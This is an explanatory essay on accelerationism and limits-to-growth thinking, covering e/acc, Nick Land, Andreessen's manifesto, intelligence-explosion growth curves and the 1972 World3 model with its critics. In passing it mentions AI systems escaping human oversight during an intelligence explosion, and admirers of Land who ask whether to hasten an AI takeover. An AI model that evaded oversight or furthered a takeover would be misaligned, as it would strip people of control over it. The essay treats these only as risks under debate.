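# Accelerationism and Limits to Growth: Is Technological Progress Bounded, and Would a Technology Explosion Be Dangerous?

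## What do the two sides disagree about?

Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up technological change, and usually economic growth too. Its most visible current form is effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and favours building advanced AI quickly and with little restraint. Limits-to-growth thinkers expect growth to stop or reverse because of finite resources, energy or room for waste, or because of diminishing returns. A third group expects technology to advance explosively, mostly because of AI, and fears the consequences.

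Accelerationists and limits-to-growth thinkers are answering different questions. Limits-to-growth thinkers forecast that growth will reach a limit. Accelerationists recommend faster progress because they judge it to be safe, or at least safer than slow progress. Someone could consistently accept both the forecast and the recommendation, or neither.

The confusion is an old one. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) described a dispute over population growth between optimists, who trusted food technology and industry to provide for any number of people, and pessimists, who worried about exhausted resources and a poisoned biosphere. They judged that history favoured the optimists, since technology had kept up for over a hundred generations. But they added, somewhat playfully, that if it continued to keep up, people would eventually run out of room, so technology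 could overcome every limit in its way and still lead to disaster.

### Two questions, four positions

The two sides disagree about whether technological growth has a ceiling near enough to shape the coming decades, or perhaps the coming century. Almost nobody defends literally endless growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI, is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that the infinities in their own models will occur. A ceiling a million times above the present level would still leave room for enormous change.

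One disagreement is whether fast growth is dangerous. Speed alone would do no harm if everything sped up together, because the same events would happen sooner. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the danger arises because human thought, learning, negotiation, and the schedules of parliaments and courts do not speed up. They ask the reader to imagine that the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happened at its actual pace, but that people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Those people would make worse decisions, even though the inventions were the same.

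People have held all four combinations of answers to these two questions. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023, thinks that progress has no ceiling worth worrying about and that its speed isn't dangerous. The manifesto, as quoted in Fortune (2023), describes an engine of "perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". It also looks forward to an "intelligence takeoff". Another Fortune article (2023) reports that he entirely rejects the familiar fears about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a takeoff, but think the resulting burst of technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. They don't claim that the fast path would be worse overall than the slow one. Their disagreement with Andreessen therefore has little to do with whether explosive progress is possible.

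The classic warning from those who expect a ceiling is *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, which predicted that growth would overshoot its limits and collapse. A recent paper, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), similarly calls exponential growth explosive and ultimately unsustainable, and warns that policymakers may underestimate how disruptive AI will be. John Stuart Mill was more hopeful about a ceiling. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he expected the growth of wealth to end in a "stationary state", which he thought would be, on the whole, better than the life of his own day. He hoped people would choose it before necessity forced them to.

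| | Little danger | Serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| **No ceiling near enough to matter** | Andreessen | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| **A ceiling near enough to matter** | Mill | *The Limits to Growth*; *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* |

The word "danger" means different things in the two rows. In the 1972 report, the danger is overshoot, in which an economy grows past what its resources can support and then shrinks painfully. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, the danger is that powerful technologies arrive faster than institutions can learn to handle them. The two fears are also partly in tension. If a ceiling stopped AI and technology soon, there would be no explosion to fear, so anyone who fears one has to believe that the relevant ceilings are fairly high.

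### Three kinds of explosion

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965, in a passage that Ord quotes, that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Current writers differ over how fast the result must be to deserve the name. For Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill a rapid increase in capabilities is enough, once AI systems can design and build their successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask for more: advances that would otherwise take years must fit into months or less. (Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio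 and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is not a fringe definition.)

A *technology explosion* is when many decades of ordinary technological progress happen within a few years, across medicine, materials, energy and weapons as well as computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI development continues on its default path. An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth in physical production caused by machines that build more machines. Factories have never grown this way because machines have needed people to work alongside them, and eventually there aren't enough workers for more machines. Robots that could replace nearly all skilled manual labour would remove that shortage.

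The three form a chain. Better AI supplies more research labour, more research produces better robots, among other things, and robots build factories, power stations and chip plants, which provide more chips and power for AI. But each link can fail. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems superhuman in general might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. In that case there would be an intelligence explosion without a technology explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a technology explosion could also start without a self-improvement loop in AI software, because ordinary scaling of AI could supply enough research effort.

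Each stage also brings different dangers. Humans could lose oversight of AI systems during an intelligence explosion alone, before any new drug or weapon left the laboratory. A technology explosion could produce new pathogens. Vastly larger nuclear arsenals, or the stripping of land and sea for materials, would require an industrial explosion.

### Three growth curves

*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the amount added each year is proportional to the amount already there. If A is the quantity and k the rate, then dA/dt = kA. At 2% a year a quantity doubles every 35 years, whether it is small or huge. Ten doublings take 350 years and multiply it by about 1,000, and twenty take 700 years and multiply it by about a million. The curve gets very steep, but the quantity is finite at every date.

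*Hyperbolic growth* is growth whose percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, dA/dt = kA², doubling the quantity doubles its percentage growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 35 years, the second takes 17.5, the third 8.75, and so on. These times add up to 70 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Mathematicians call the point where the curve becomes vertical a singularity, which gives the phrase "technological singularity" its mathematical connotation.

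No real process can follow such a curve to the end. In this example, the twenty-first doubling would have to happen in about 18 minutes. Ord explains the difficulty using what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. His example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the very chips they were improving. If the chips double in speed after two years, the researchers think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the model gives infinite speed after four years in total. This happens only because each trip round the loop takes half as long as the last. If the loop has any minimum duration, such as the time to build a chip or train a model, only finitely many improvements can happen by a given date, each adding a finite amount, so the speed stays finite.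 Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time. He thinks it very unlikely that real loops can do this.

Growth need not stop when a hyperbolic curve breaks down, and the level may still rise a long way. Ord sketches a plausible sequence in which AI research speeds up until the loop cannot get any shorter, growth continues for a while at a new and much faster exponential rate, and only later does it bend towards a ceiling. An accelerationist and a worried forecaster can therefore both accept that the singularity is a mathematical artefact without conceding much of their case.

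*Logistic growth*, the levelling-off curve, starts out almost exponentially and flattens as it nears a ceiling K. The equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). While A is small the bracket is close to 1 and hardly matters, when A reaches half of K the percentage growth rate has halved, and as A approaches K growth dies away. Here are the three curves with a starting level of 1, a first doubling of about 35 years in each case, and a ceiling of 100 for the logistic curve:

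| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 52.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 70 | 4 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 105 | 8 | – | 7.5 |
| 210 | 64 | – | 39 |
| 350 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

The exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 7% for the first century, which is smaller than the error in most historical data. A record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence for or against a future ceiling, and people who extrapolate the two curves can disagree for a long time about the same data.

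World population is the best-documented case of a hyperbolic trend that stopped holding. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, with a typical deviation of about 7%. They reasoned that because humans communicate and cooperate, a larger population becomes better at keeping itself alive, whereas fruit flies in a bottle only compete. The fitted curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe this and meant it as an illustration. The formula gives roughly 50 billion people for 2023, when the actual figure was 8.06 billion. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that a hyperbola fits the data well from about 1700 to 2000, after which population falls below the curve. He predicts a peak in 2030. The data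 clearly show the departure from the curve, but the date of the peak is much less certain, because he chose a formula that would peak where the hyperbola becomes infinite.

The shape of AI's growth curve is still disputed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that self-improving AI could in principle grow hyperbolically, but that growth rates typically fall well before any singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) claims that a slowdown is already visible. It re-analyses data from METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time skilled humans take. Of the three curve types the paper compares within its own model, an S-curve fits best by a wide margin. That fit puts the turning point for the underlying models in November 2024 and another, for their step-by-step reasoning, in the near future, and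 projects a plateau soon after.

That is weak evidence for a ceiling, for the reason the table shows. According to the paper itself, its curve and METR's exponential are also not directly comparable, because they minimise different kinds of error. Seven months later, Chan and colleagues still described rapid improvement, with the best systems completing AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. METR's measurements may not settle the matter either, because its tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, as Ord notes, and METR says it cannot estimate horizons beyond that.

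### Growth of what?

People who argue about "growth" may mean any of four quantities. Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces. Resource use is measured in physical units, such as tonnes of ore, joules of energy or hectares of land, and includes emissions. Knowledge is the stock of discoveries, designs and methods. Capability is what a technology can do, such as how strong a material is or which tasks an AI system can complete. Even if one of these has a limit, the others may be able to keep rising.

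Limits-to-growth arguments most often link output to resource use. There is some historical support for this link. Yakovenko finds that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose nearly linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. But the link is not mathematically necessary. Output can grow at 2% a year on a constant supply of energy if each joule yields 2% more value every year. Both sides can use this example. Accelerationists can point out that a cap on energy would not immediately cap output. Proponents of limits can respond that endless growth under the cap would require each joule to keep yielding more value, reaching a thousand times today's level after 350 years.

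Capability can grow faster or more slowly than resource use. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) when it was released in late 2022, and that within three years a faster and better model cost about $0.04. Price is only a rough guide to resource use, but a 500-fold fall suggests much more capability from each chip and each joule. *From AGI to ASI* raises the reverse possibility that diminishing returns could make steady, linear gains in capability require exponentially growing amounts of computation. AI companies' resource use would then grow explosively even though their progress was ordinary.

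Capability is also hard to measure on any single scale, and whether its growth looks explosive can depend on the scale chosen. Ord gives the example of a system whose success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. These gains shrink as the rate approaches its ceiling of 100%, but the same improvements raise the average number of tasks between failures from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and that number would be infinite if the system became perfect. METR's task lengths behave somewhat like the second measure, so even an infinite score would mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It might still learn slowly or lack originality.

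The limits that matter therefore depend on the kind of explosion. A shortage of energy or materials would most directly limit an industrial explosion, which consists of physical growth. Chan and colleagues concentrate on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. A shortage would do much less to stop that, because better algorithms can run on existing chips.

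## Why do accelerationists want faster progress?

Accelerationists agree that technology should advance faster, but for incompatible reasons. They have included a philosopher who expected capitalism to eliminate humanity, two left-wing theorists who hoped better technology would help end capitalism, and a venture capitalist who thinks markets and technology together benefit everyone.

### From Nick Land to e/acc

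The idea is older than its name. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, some French theorists of the 1970s suspected that people could only get beyond capitalism by intensifying it. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked in *Anti-Oedipus* whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further in the direction it was moving. Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, revived the second option in the 1990s. He wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" in "Meltdown", a 1994 text that his group at Warwick, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, kept online.

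Land saw capitalism as an artificial intelligence building itself out of human resources. At first he and his colleagues claimed that the process would escape capitalism's control, but in his later writings he gave up hope of a non-capitalist future. His 2017 *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* compares acceleration to a brake failure, with events leaving societies less and less time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about much the same problem, but they want institutions to prepare for it.

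Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, named it in 2010. In 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted the name for the left in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalism moves fast but mostly produces patent wars and marginally better gadgets, when it could have produced space travel and the three-hour working day that Keynes predicted in 1930. They want to use economic planning to repurpose the infrastructure capitalism has built for common ends. *A Marxist heresy?* makes the good objection that repurposing technology changes its direction, which isn't the same as speeding it up.

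Effective accelerationism (e/acc) has little to do with that left-wing project. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that someone calling himself "Beff Jezos" announced it on Twitter in May 2022, partly as a joke. Its main adversaries were AI safety researchers and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The name e/acc mocks that movement's name. *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing and AI at Google X and then founded Extropic, a computing startup. Two months after the announcement, Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which presents capitalism as a form of intelligence and economic growth as a continuation of evolution.

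The best-known statement, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), came from outside the founding group. Andreessen borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and lists Land, Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". But Land expected the machine to discard people, while Andreessen insists that it works for them.

| | Capitalism | Human survival | What acceleration is for |
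|---|---|---|---|
| **Land** | The process that accelerates, and that nobody can brake | Humans do not last | Nothing beyond the process itself |
| **Williams and Srnicek** | Holds technology back and should give way to planning | At risk, above all from climate breakdown | Less work and collective control over society |
| **Jezos and bayeslord** | A form of intelligence that finds and uses resources | No special loyalty to biological life | Spreading intelligence through the universe |
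| **Andreessen** | The best way to organise technology | Humans multiply to 50 billion or more | Material abundance |

E/acc's followers are more divided on human survival than its founding notes suggest. According to an essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, most of them probably just expect AI to remain a useful tool. The founders have said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare and object only to letting fear guide technology.

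By 2025 the left-wing movement had mostly faded, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, wrote that few people still claimed the name. Those who did included far-right extremists, who use it for violence meant to hasten social conflict. He found that the idea survived in the corporate world as e/acc. Andreessen's firm still promotes his original case. On 1 January 2026 it re-released a podcast episode about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). Land also has a following in San Francisco. Kritik Bakış's profile, *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), describes admirers who ask whether they should hasten an AI takeover instead of trying to stop it.

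### The thermodynamic argument

Jezos and bayeslord begin with physics. They leave one premise mostly unstated, and with that premise written out as the third step their argument runs:

1. When an energy source drives matter, the matter tends to organise itself so that it captures and dissipates more energy (that is, turns more usable energy into waste heat).
2. Life, intelligence and markets are products of this tendency, and a growing civilisation carries it further.
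3. People ought to further the tendency.
4. Therefore people ought to speed up the growth of civilisation and of the technology behind it.

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who studies systems that an outside energy source keeps away from equilibrium. He builds on the general result that, in such systems, a process that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reversal, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose light or vibration keeps adding energy to a collection of particles. Occasionally the particles fall into an arrangement that absorbs energy well, and the heat they release as they do so makes the change unlikely to reverse. Over many such steps, the collection can come to look adapted to its energy source. England calls this *dissipative adaptation*.

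England's 2013 paper *Statistical physics of self-replication* applies the same reasoning to things that copy themselves. If a replicator makes copies at rate g and they spontaneously fall apart at rate δ, each copying must produce entropy of at least k ln(g/δ). Fast-growing, durable replicators must therefore dissipate a higher minimum amount of energy. This supports a modest version of the first premise, since growth and complex order do require energy to be dissipated.

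It doesn't support the stronger claim in the notes, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that dissipate more. England's bound is a minimum, and a replicator can waste any amount of energy above it without growing faster. The exponential also compares a process with its own reversal, not one future with another. In the simplest case, the relative probability of two futures A and B from the same starting point is

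P(A)/P(B) = e^((Q_A − Q_B)/kT) × P(A reverses)/P(B reverses).

The first factor makes a future that releases more heat more likely, but the second may make it less likely by just as much. Burning a library would release a lot of heat, yet the books sit unburned for centuries because ordinary conditions almost never ignite them. So dissipation alone isn't enough to predict which future is likely. Extending the result from particles to firms and civilisations is an analogy at best, because nobody has derived the behaviour of a market from England's equations.

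Even a perfect physical theory would leave the third premise unsupported. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay is friendly to e/acc but rejects this step. In its example, AIs rearrange all the atoms in the solar system into one intricate crystal. That arrangement would be extraordinarily improbable, but it might be of no use to anyone, because whether the work energy does is useful depends on what somebody wants.

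E/acc supporters have a reply, which a contributor to the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports with some irritation: there is no point in fighting the universe, because you'll lose. But if the outcome is certain, it doesn't need a movement to promote it. (Whether technological progress is in fact inevitable is a separate dispute.)

A better reply states the missing premise that intelligence and consciousness are good and that more of them would be better. Jezos and bayeslord seem to believe this, since they want to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars. The premise makes the argument much stronger, but the moral case then rests on the value of minds, and physics only helps us work out how to promote it. The argument also depends on whether the machines that succeed us would be conscious, because acceleration could otherwise fill the universe with machines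 that experience nothing. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss this worry in their notes, claiming that unconscious intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they give no evidence for this.

Another version of the argument relies only on self-interest. Societies that stop growing lose out to societies that keep growing, so anyone who wants their own society to last should want growth. This is the most defensible version because it doesn't assume a cosmic purpose. But a society can grow fast without lasting long. Yeast in a vat of grape juice multiplies quickly until the sugar runs out or the alcohol kills it. Whether civilisation is in a similar position depends on the limits it faces and the dangers it creates, and we can't predict from thermodynamics which of the physically possible futures we will get.

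### The problem-solving argument

Andreessen's case is more down to earth. He counts three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population, and he accepts that resource use has "sharp limits, both real and political". Technology is therefore the only source that can continue indefinitely. (So even the most enthusiastic accelerationist grants the limits-to-growth side something, though he also wants to multiply energy use a thousandfold.) From there the argument is short:

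1. Technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has caused.
2. Faster progress brings the solutions sooner.
3. Therefore faster progress leaves people with fewer material problems.

He supports the first premise with examples: the Green Revolution against starvation, electric light against darkness, and vaccines against pandemics. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else. The same impressive historical record led von Foerster and his colleagues to side with the optimists about food and industry.

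The Genetic Literacy Project published a commentary complaining that the manifesto is a list of beliefs with hardly any evidence. That is a little unfair, since the manifesto does give examples, but they are all successes, and they come from societies that survived long enough to record them. They show that technology has solved many problems, but not whether it will solve the next one in time.

Faster progress also brings new problems sooner, which weakens the second premise. Suppose that technology creates one serious problem a year and each takes ten years to solve, so that about ten are unsolved at any time. If everything happens twice as fast, there are two new problems a year and each takes five years, so there are still about ten. But suppose that half of the original ten years went on research and the other half on passing laws, negotiating treaties and changing habits. If problems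 arrive twice as fast but only the research speeds up, each takes seven and a half years to solve, and the number unsolved rises to about fifteen. This difficulty doesn't arise for problems that come from nature, such as most diseases, so faster progress on those is a clear gain.

Andreessen would answer that caution also does harm, because slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths. His main historical example is nuclear power, which he thinks could have provided almost unlimited clean energy if precautionary regulation had not held it back. He may be right about the energy, but in this example the technology already existed, and the problem remained because people did not deploy it. That fits Williams and Srnicek's view better than Andreessen's, since they think technology is necessary for solving large problems but never sufficient without political action.

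He also notes that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. But the US population has roughly tripled since then, and warming depends on total emissions. The problem-solving argument is therefore a good reason to expect progress on problems that give people time to learn, but it is much weaker when the first serious failure would be irreversible.

### Left accelerationists and degrowth

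Advocates of *degrowth* want rich societies to reduce production and consumption in order to become fairer and less destructive. They sound like the exact opposite of accelerationists, but Vansintjan (2017), in *Accelerationism… and degrowth?*, found that they agree with the left-wing kind about a good deal. He had been involved with degrowth researchers in Barcelona before he moved to London, where accelerationist ideas were popular among activists. Both groups want a basic income, shorter working hours and democratic control of technology. (By then Williams and Srnicek had distanced themselves from the word "accelerationism", because of its right-wing associations.)

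Williams and Srnicek disagree with Vansintjan mainly about efficiency. In their book *Inventing the Future*, they suggest that automation would reduce energy use by making production more efficient, and that a four-day week would save energy on commuting. Vansintjan objects that efficiency makes things cheaper and so encourages people to use more of them, which economists call the *rebound effect*. If a new machine halves the energy needed for each product, energy use falls by a quarter if people buy 50% more of the product, but rises by half if they buy three times as much. He concludes that without limits on total use, greater efficiency will probably increase consumption of energy and materials.

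That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because the outcome depends on how much demand responds in each case. But he is right that efficiency doesn't guarantee a reduction. Left accelerationists could answer this, because they already want a planned economy, and planners could cap energy use. If they accepted such a cap, much of this disagreement would disappear. Vansintjan complains that they don't propose one, even though they open their manifesto with climate breakdown. He adds that automation in rich countries can mean more mines and cleared forests elsewhere.

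The two groups also mean different things by "speed". Degrowth advocates mean the rate at which an economy consumes energy and materials, while Williams and Srnicek mean the rate at which social relations change. In principle, a society could speed up in the second sense while slowing down in the first.

Left accelerationists also object to the strategy of local, consensus-based activism, which they call "folk politics", because they think it cannot defeat a global system. Their example is Argentina's economic crisis, when neighbourhood assemblies and worker-run factories spread but never came close to replacing the state. Vansintjan replies that replacing the state is the wrong test, because such groups can run kitchens, clinics and schools successfully without it. He concedes, though, that degrowth has no good account of how a whole society would slow down. Other critics on the left doubt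 that acceleration can serve their ends at all. According to *Critique of Accelerationism*, the theorist Franco Berardi thinks it only makes capital more powerful.

### The concentration-of-power argument

Many e/acc supporters fear that attempts to slow AI would put it under the control of a few companies or governments. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give great power to those who control it.
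2. Pauses, licences and safety rules will leave that control in fewer hands, because large firms can afford to comply and governments decide who gets permission.
3. Power concentrated in this way is a greater danger than fast and open development.
4. Therefore governments should not restrain AI.

The second premise is somewhat plausible. In 2023, while leading AI companies were telling US senators that they wanted to work with government, some onlookers suspected them of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. Jezos and bayeslord argue more generally against central control. They say that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that if the people at the top become corrupt, the whole system fails. They also cite a theorem by the biologist R. A. Fisher, according to which a population's average fitness improves faster when its members vary more in fitness. Regulation, they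 argue, reduces variety and so makes society slower to adapt. But natural selection improves a population by letting the worse variants fail. That is tolerable only if each failure stays small and local, which would not be true of an AI system that harmed everyone.

The main objection is that fast progress can also concentrate power. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable, so the same six-month lead gives the company far more power. Andreessen trusts markets to prevent monopolies, but Williams and Srnicek consider monopolisation a normal result of capitalism, and e/acc's founders offer no evidence that AI will be different.

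Supporters can reply that open publication would shorten the lead, since rivals could copy the best systems within weeks. That might work, but companies would have to give up their most valuable secrets, and everyone who wanted to misuse the systems would get them too. Vitalik Buterin, who also fears centralised control, proposes *defensive accelerationism*, which would speed up protective technologies in particular.

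Both sides also question each other's motives. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls e/acc a thin philosophical veneer over the technology industry's usual impulses, and investors like Andreessen do stand to gain from light regulation. E/acc supporters make a similar accusation against AI companies that ask for regulation. Neither accusation shows whether a particular rule would spread or concentrate power. A costly licence for every developer would probably favour the largest firms, but safety requirements that applied only to those firms probably would not.

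The third premise depends on how someone estimates the two dangers. Suppose a person puts the chance of disaster from uncontrolled AI at 1%, and the chance that a small group uses AI to seize power permanently at 20%. If accelerating doubled the first risk and halved the second, it would reduce the total from 21% to 12%. For someone who puts both at 10%, it would raise the total from 20% to 25%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how two people who both dread concentrated power could reasonably disagree about whether to slow down. Acceleration could also increase the risk of a seizure of power, rather than halve it, if a fast race strengthens whoever is ahead.

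## How has the 1972 Limits to Growth forecast fared?

Andreessen accepts that natural resources are limited, but he expects technology to keep overcoming those limits. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) tested that idea with World3, a computer model of the world. In every run that relied on technology alone, growth ended in collapse before 2100. The MIT study was part of a project that began with the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials.

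### How World3 works

World3 tracks population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Two feedback loops drive growth: more people have more children, and more factories make more machines for new factories. Other loops hold growth back. As mines run down, extracting what remains takes more capital, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests, and hunger raises the death rate. Rising incomes also lead people to want fewer children, but only after a generation or two.

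The logistic curve flattens smoothly because growth responds immediately to the distance from the ceiling. In World3 the response is delayed. Suppose the world can sustainably use 100 units of a resource a year, and people start cutting back only 20 years after they pass that level. If use grows at 3% a year, it will reach about 181 units before they cut back. At 0.5% a year, it will reach only about 110. So a delay that hardly matters in a slow-growing economy can be disastrous in a fast-growing one.

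An overshoot could end in a gentle return to 100, but Meadows and colleagues expected collapse because exceeding the limit also lowers it, for example when overworked soil erodes. By the time people react, the sustainable level might have fallen to 70.

Some of the delays are outside anyone's control. In a simulation by Meadows and colleagues, the world starts phasing out the insecticide DDT in 1970 and stops using it by 2000. The amount of DDT in fish keeps rising for more than ten years and doesn't return to its 1970 level until 1995. A young population can also keep growing for as long as 70 years after couples start having too few children to replace themselves.

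### What the runs showed

The "standard run" assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy worked. It also assumed that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. But use kept growing, extraction took more and more capital, and eventually investment could no longer replace worn-out machinery. Industry then collapsed, and so did farming, because farms had come to depend on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Population fell some time later.

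Meadows and colleagues then added better technology, mostly from 1975 onwards:

| Assumptions | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, plus recycling that cuts the need for new materials by three quarters | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut by three quarters | Food shortage |
| The same, with doubled crop yields | Pollution |
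| Recycling and pollution control, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| All of these together | Resource depletion, pollution and food shortage |

The run with doubled crop yields shows the mechanism best. Each unit of industrial output causes a quarter as much pollution, but output grows fourfold, which cancels the gain. Meadows and colleagues concluded that technology could postpone the end of growth but not prevent it. They thought a stable and fairly comfortable world was possible if people also chose to limit population and industrial growth.

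The book is often said to have predicted that oil, gold and other materials would run out by 2000. It didn't. The mistake probably comes from a table of 19 resources, which shows how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. If reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows at rate r, they last

T = ln(rs + 1)/r years.

Oil had 31 years left at constant use, but only 20 if use grew at 3.9% a year. On this measure, known reserves of ten of the 19 resources would have been gone by 2000. But the next column assumes that new discoveries multiply reserves by five, and in that column only gold runs out by then. Meadows and colleagues' own forecast was that most of the important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years. (They did quote a warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century.)

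*The Limits to Growth* also says that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". But elsewhere it says that, without a major change in the present system, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This conditional forecast has a deadline of about 2072, so it hasn't failed yet.

### Did the model assume its conclusion?

Resources for the Future's *Limits to the Growth Debate* recounts that two of the organisation's senior staff, Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, reviewed the study in the *Washington Post* on the day of its launch. They complained that the results were very sensitive to highly uncertain assumptions. Meadows and colleagues, however, thought the pattern of growth and collapse came from the structure of the feedback loops, so even rather large errors in the data would usually change only its timing.

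A group at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique in 1973, called *Models of Doom* in the United States. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a critical essay by eoinaldo, reports that the group found that starting the model in 1850 instead of 1900 produced a collapse in 1970. That is a serious objection, because whatever saved the real world from collapse must be missing from the model. A defender could answer that settings chosen for the twentieth century need not suit 1850, but in that case they may also be wrong for 2050.

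The Sussex researchers expected societies to adapt, partly through new technology and partly through changes in policy and behaviour. Saes and Miyamoto (2012), in *Limites físicos do crescimento econômico e progresso tecnológico*, report that Christopher Freeman, who founded the Sussex research unit, agreed that an economy heavily dependent on natural resources would inevitably hit limits, but objected to the assumption that the economy would stay that way for many decades.

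The economist William Nordhaus made the most precise version of this criticism. He had attacked Forrester's World2, the predecessor of World3, in 1973. When the modellers published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, he replied with a simple growth model of his own. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, supposes that output Y depends on technology H, labour L, capital K, land T and resources R:

Y = H × L^0.6 × K^0.2 × T^0.1 × R^0.1.

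Suppose population grows at 1% a year while land stays fixed and resource use shrinks by 0.5% a year. If all inputs grew at 1%, output would keep pace with population. But land and resources, which together have an exponent of 0.2, don't grow, which lowers output growth by 0.2 percentage points a year. The decline in resource use lowers it by another 0.05 points. Technology therefore has to improve by more than 0.25% a year for living standards to rise. In developed countries it had historically improved by 1% to 2% a year. Without such improvement, living standards in this model decline for ever.

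World3 included technological improvements, but in the runs above they arrived as single steps. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, output can double twice before total pollution returns to its original level, which takes 70 years at 2% growth. Total pollution would stay at the lower level if pollution per unit kept falling as fast as output grew. Nordhaus complained that the modellers had ruled out this kind of continuing progress, a problem that their tests with more resources or higher yields could not have revealed.

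Nordhaus's own model also has a weak point. It assumes that capital and labour can replace natural resources fairly easily, so halving the supply of resources reduces output by only about 7%. If every product needed a fixed amount of some resource, halving the supply would halve output. Nordhaus acknowledged this. He showed that decline is unavoidable if an essential resource runs out and no substitutes or resource-saving technology appear. Even perfect markets couldn't prevent it, because pricing a resource correctly doesn't remove the scarcity. He concluded that the dispute was ultimately empirical and that critics would be wrong to call collapse impossible.

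Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, makes the same criticism of economists that they made of World3, arguing that mainstream growth theory assumes resources are easy to substitute and largely ignores energy. He has a point about the assumption, but that doesn't mean substitution will fail.

According to eoinaldo, Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misunderstood the model by analysing its parts in isolation, since its behaviour came from how they interact. That is a fair warning about any simplified version, but no interaction can supply steady technical progress that the equations leave out. A better defence is that the modellers had studied prices and substitution separately. In their detailed simulation of chromium, rising costs lead users to switch to other materials for 60% of its original uses, and mining lasts 125 years, compared with 95 years under their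 formula and 420 years at constant use.

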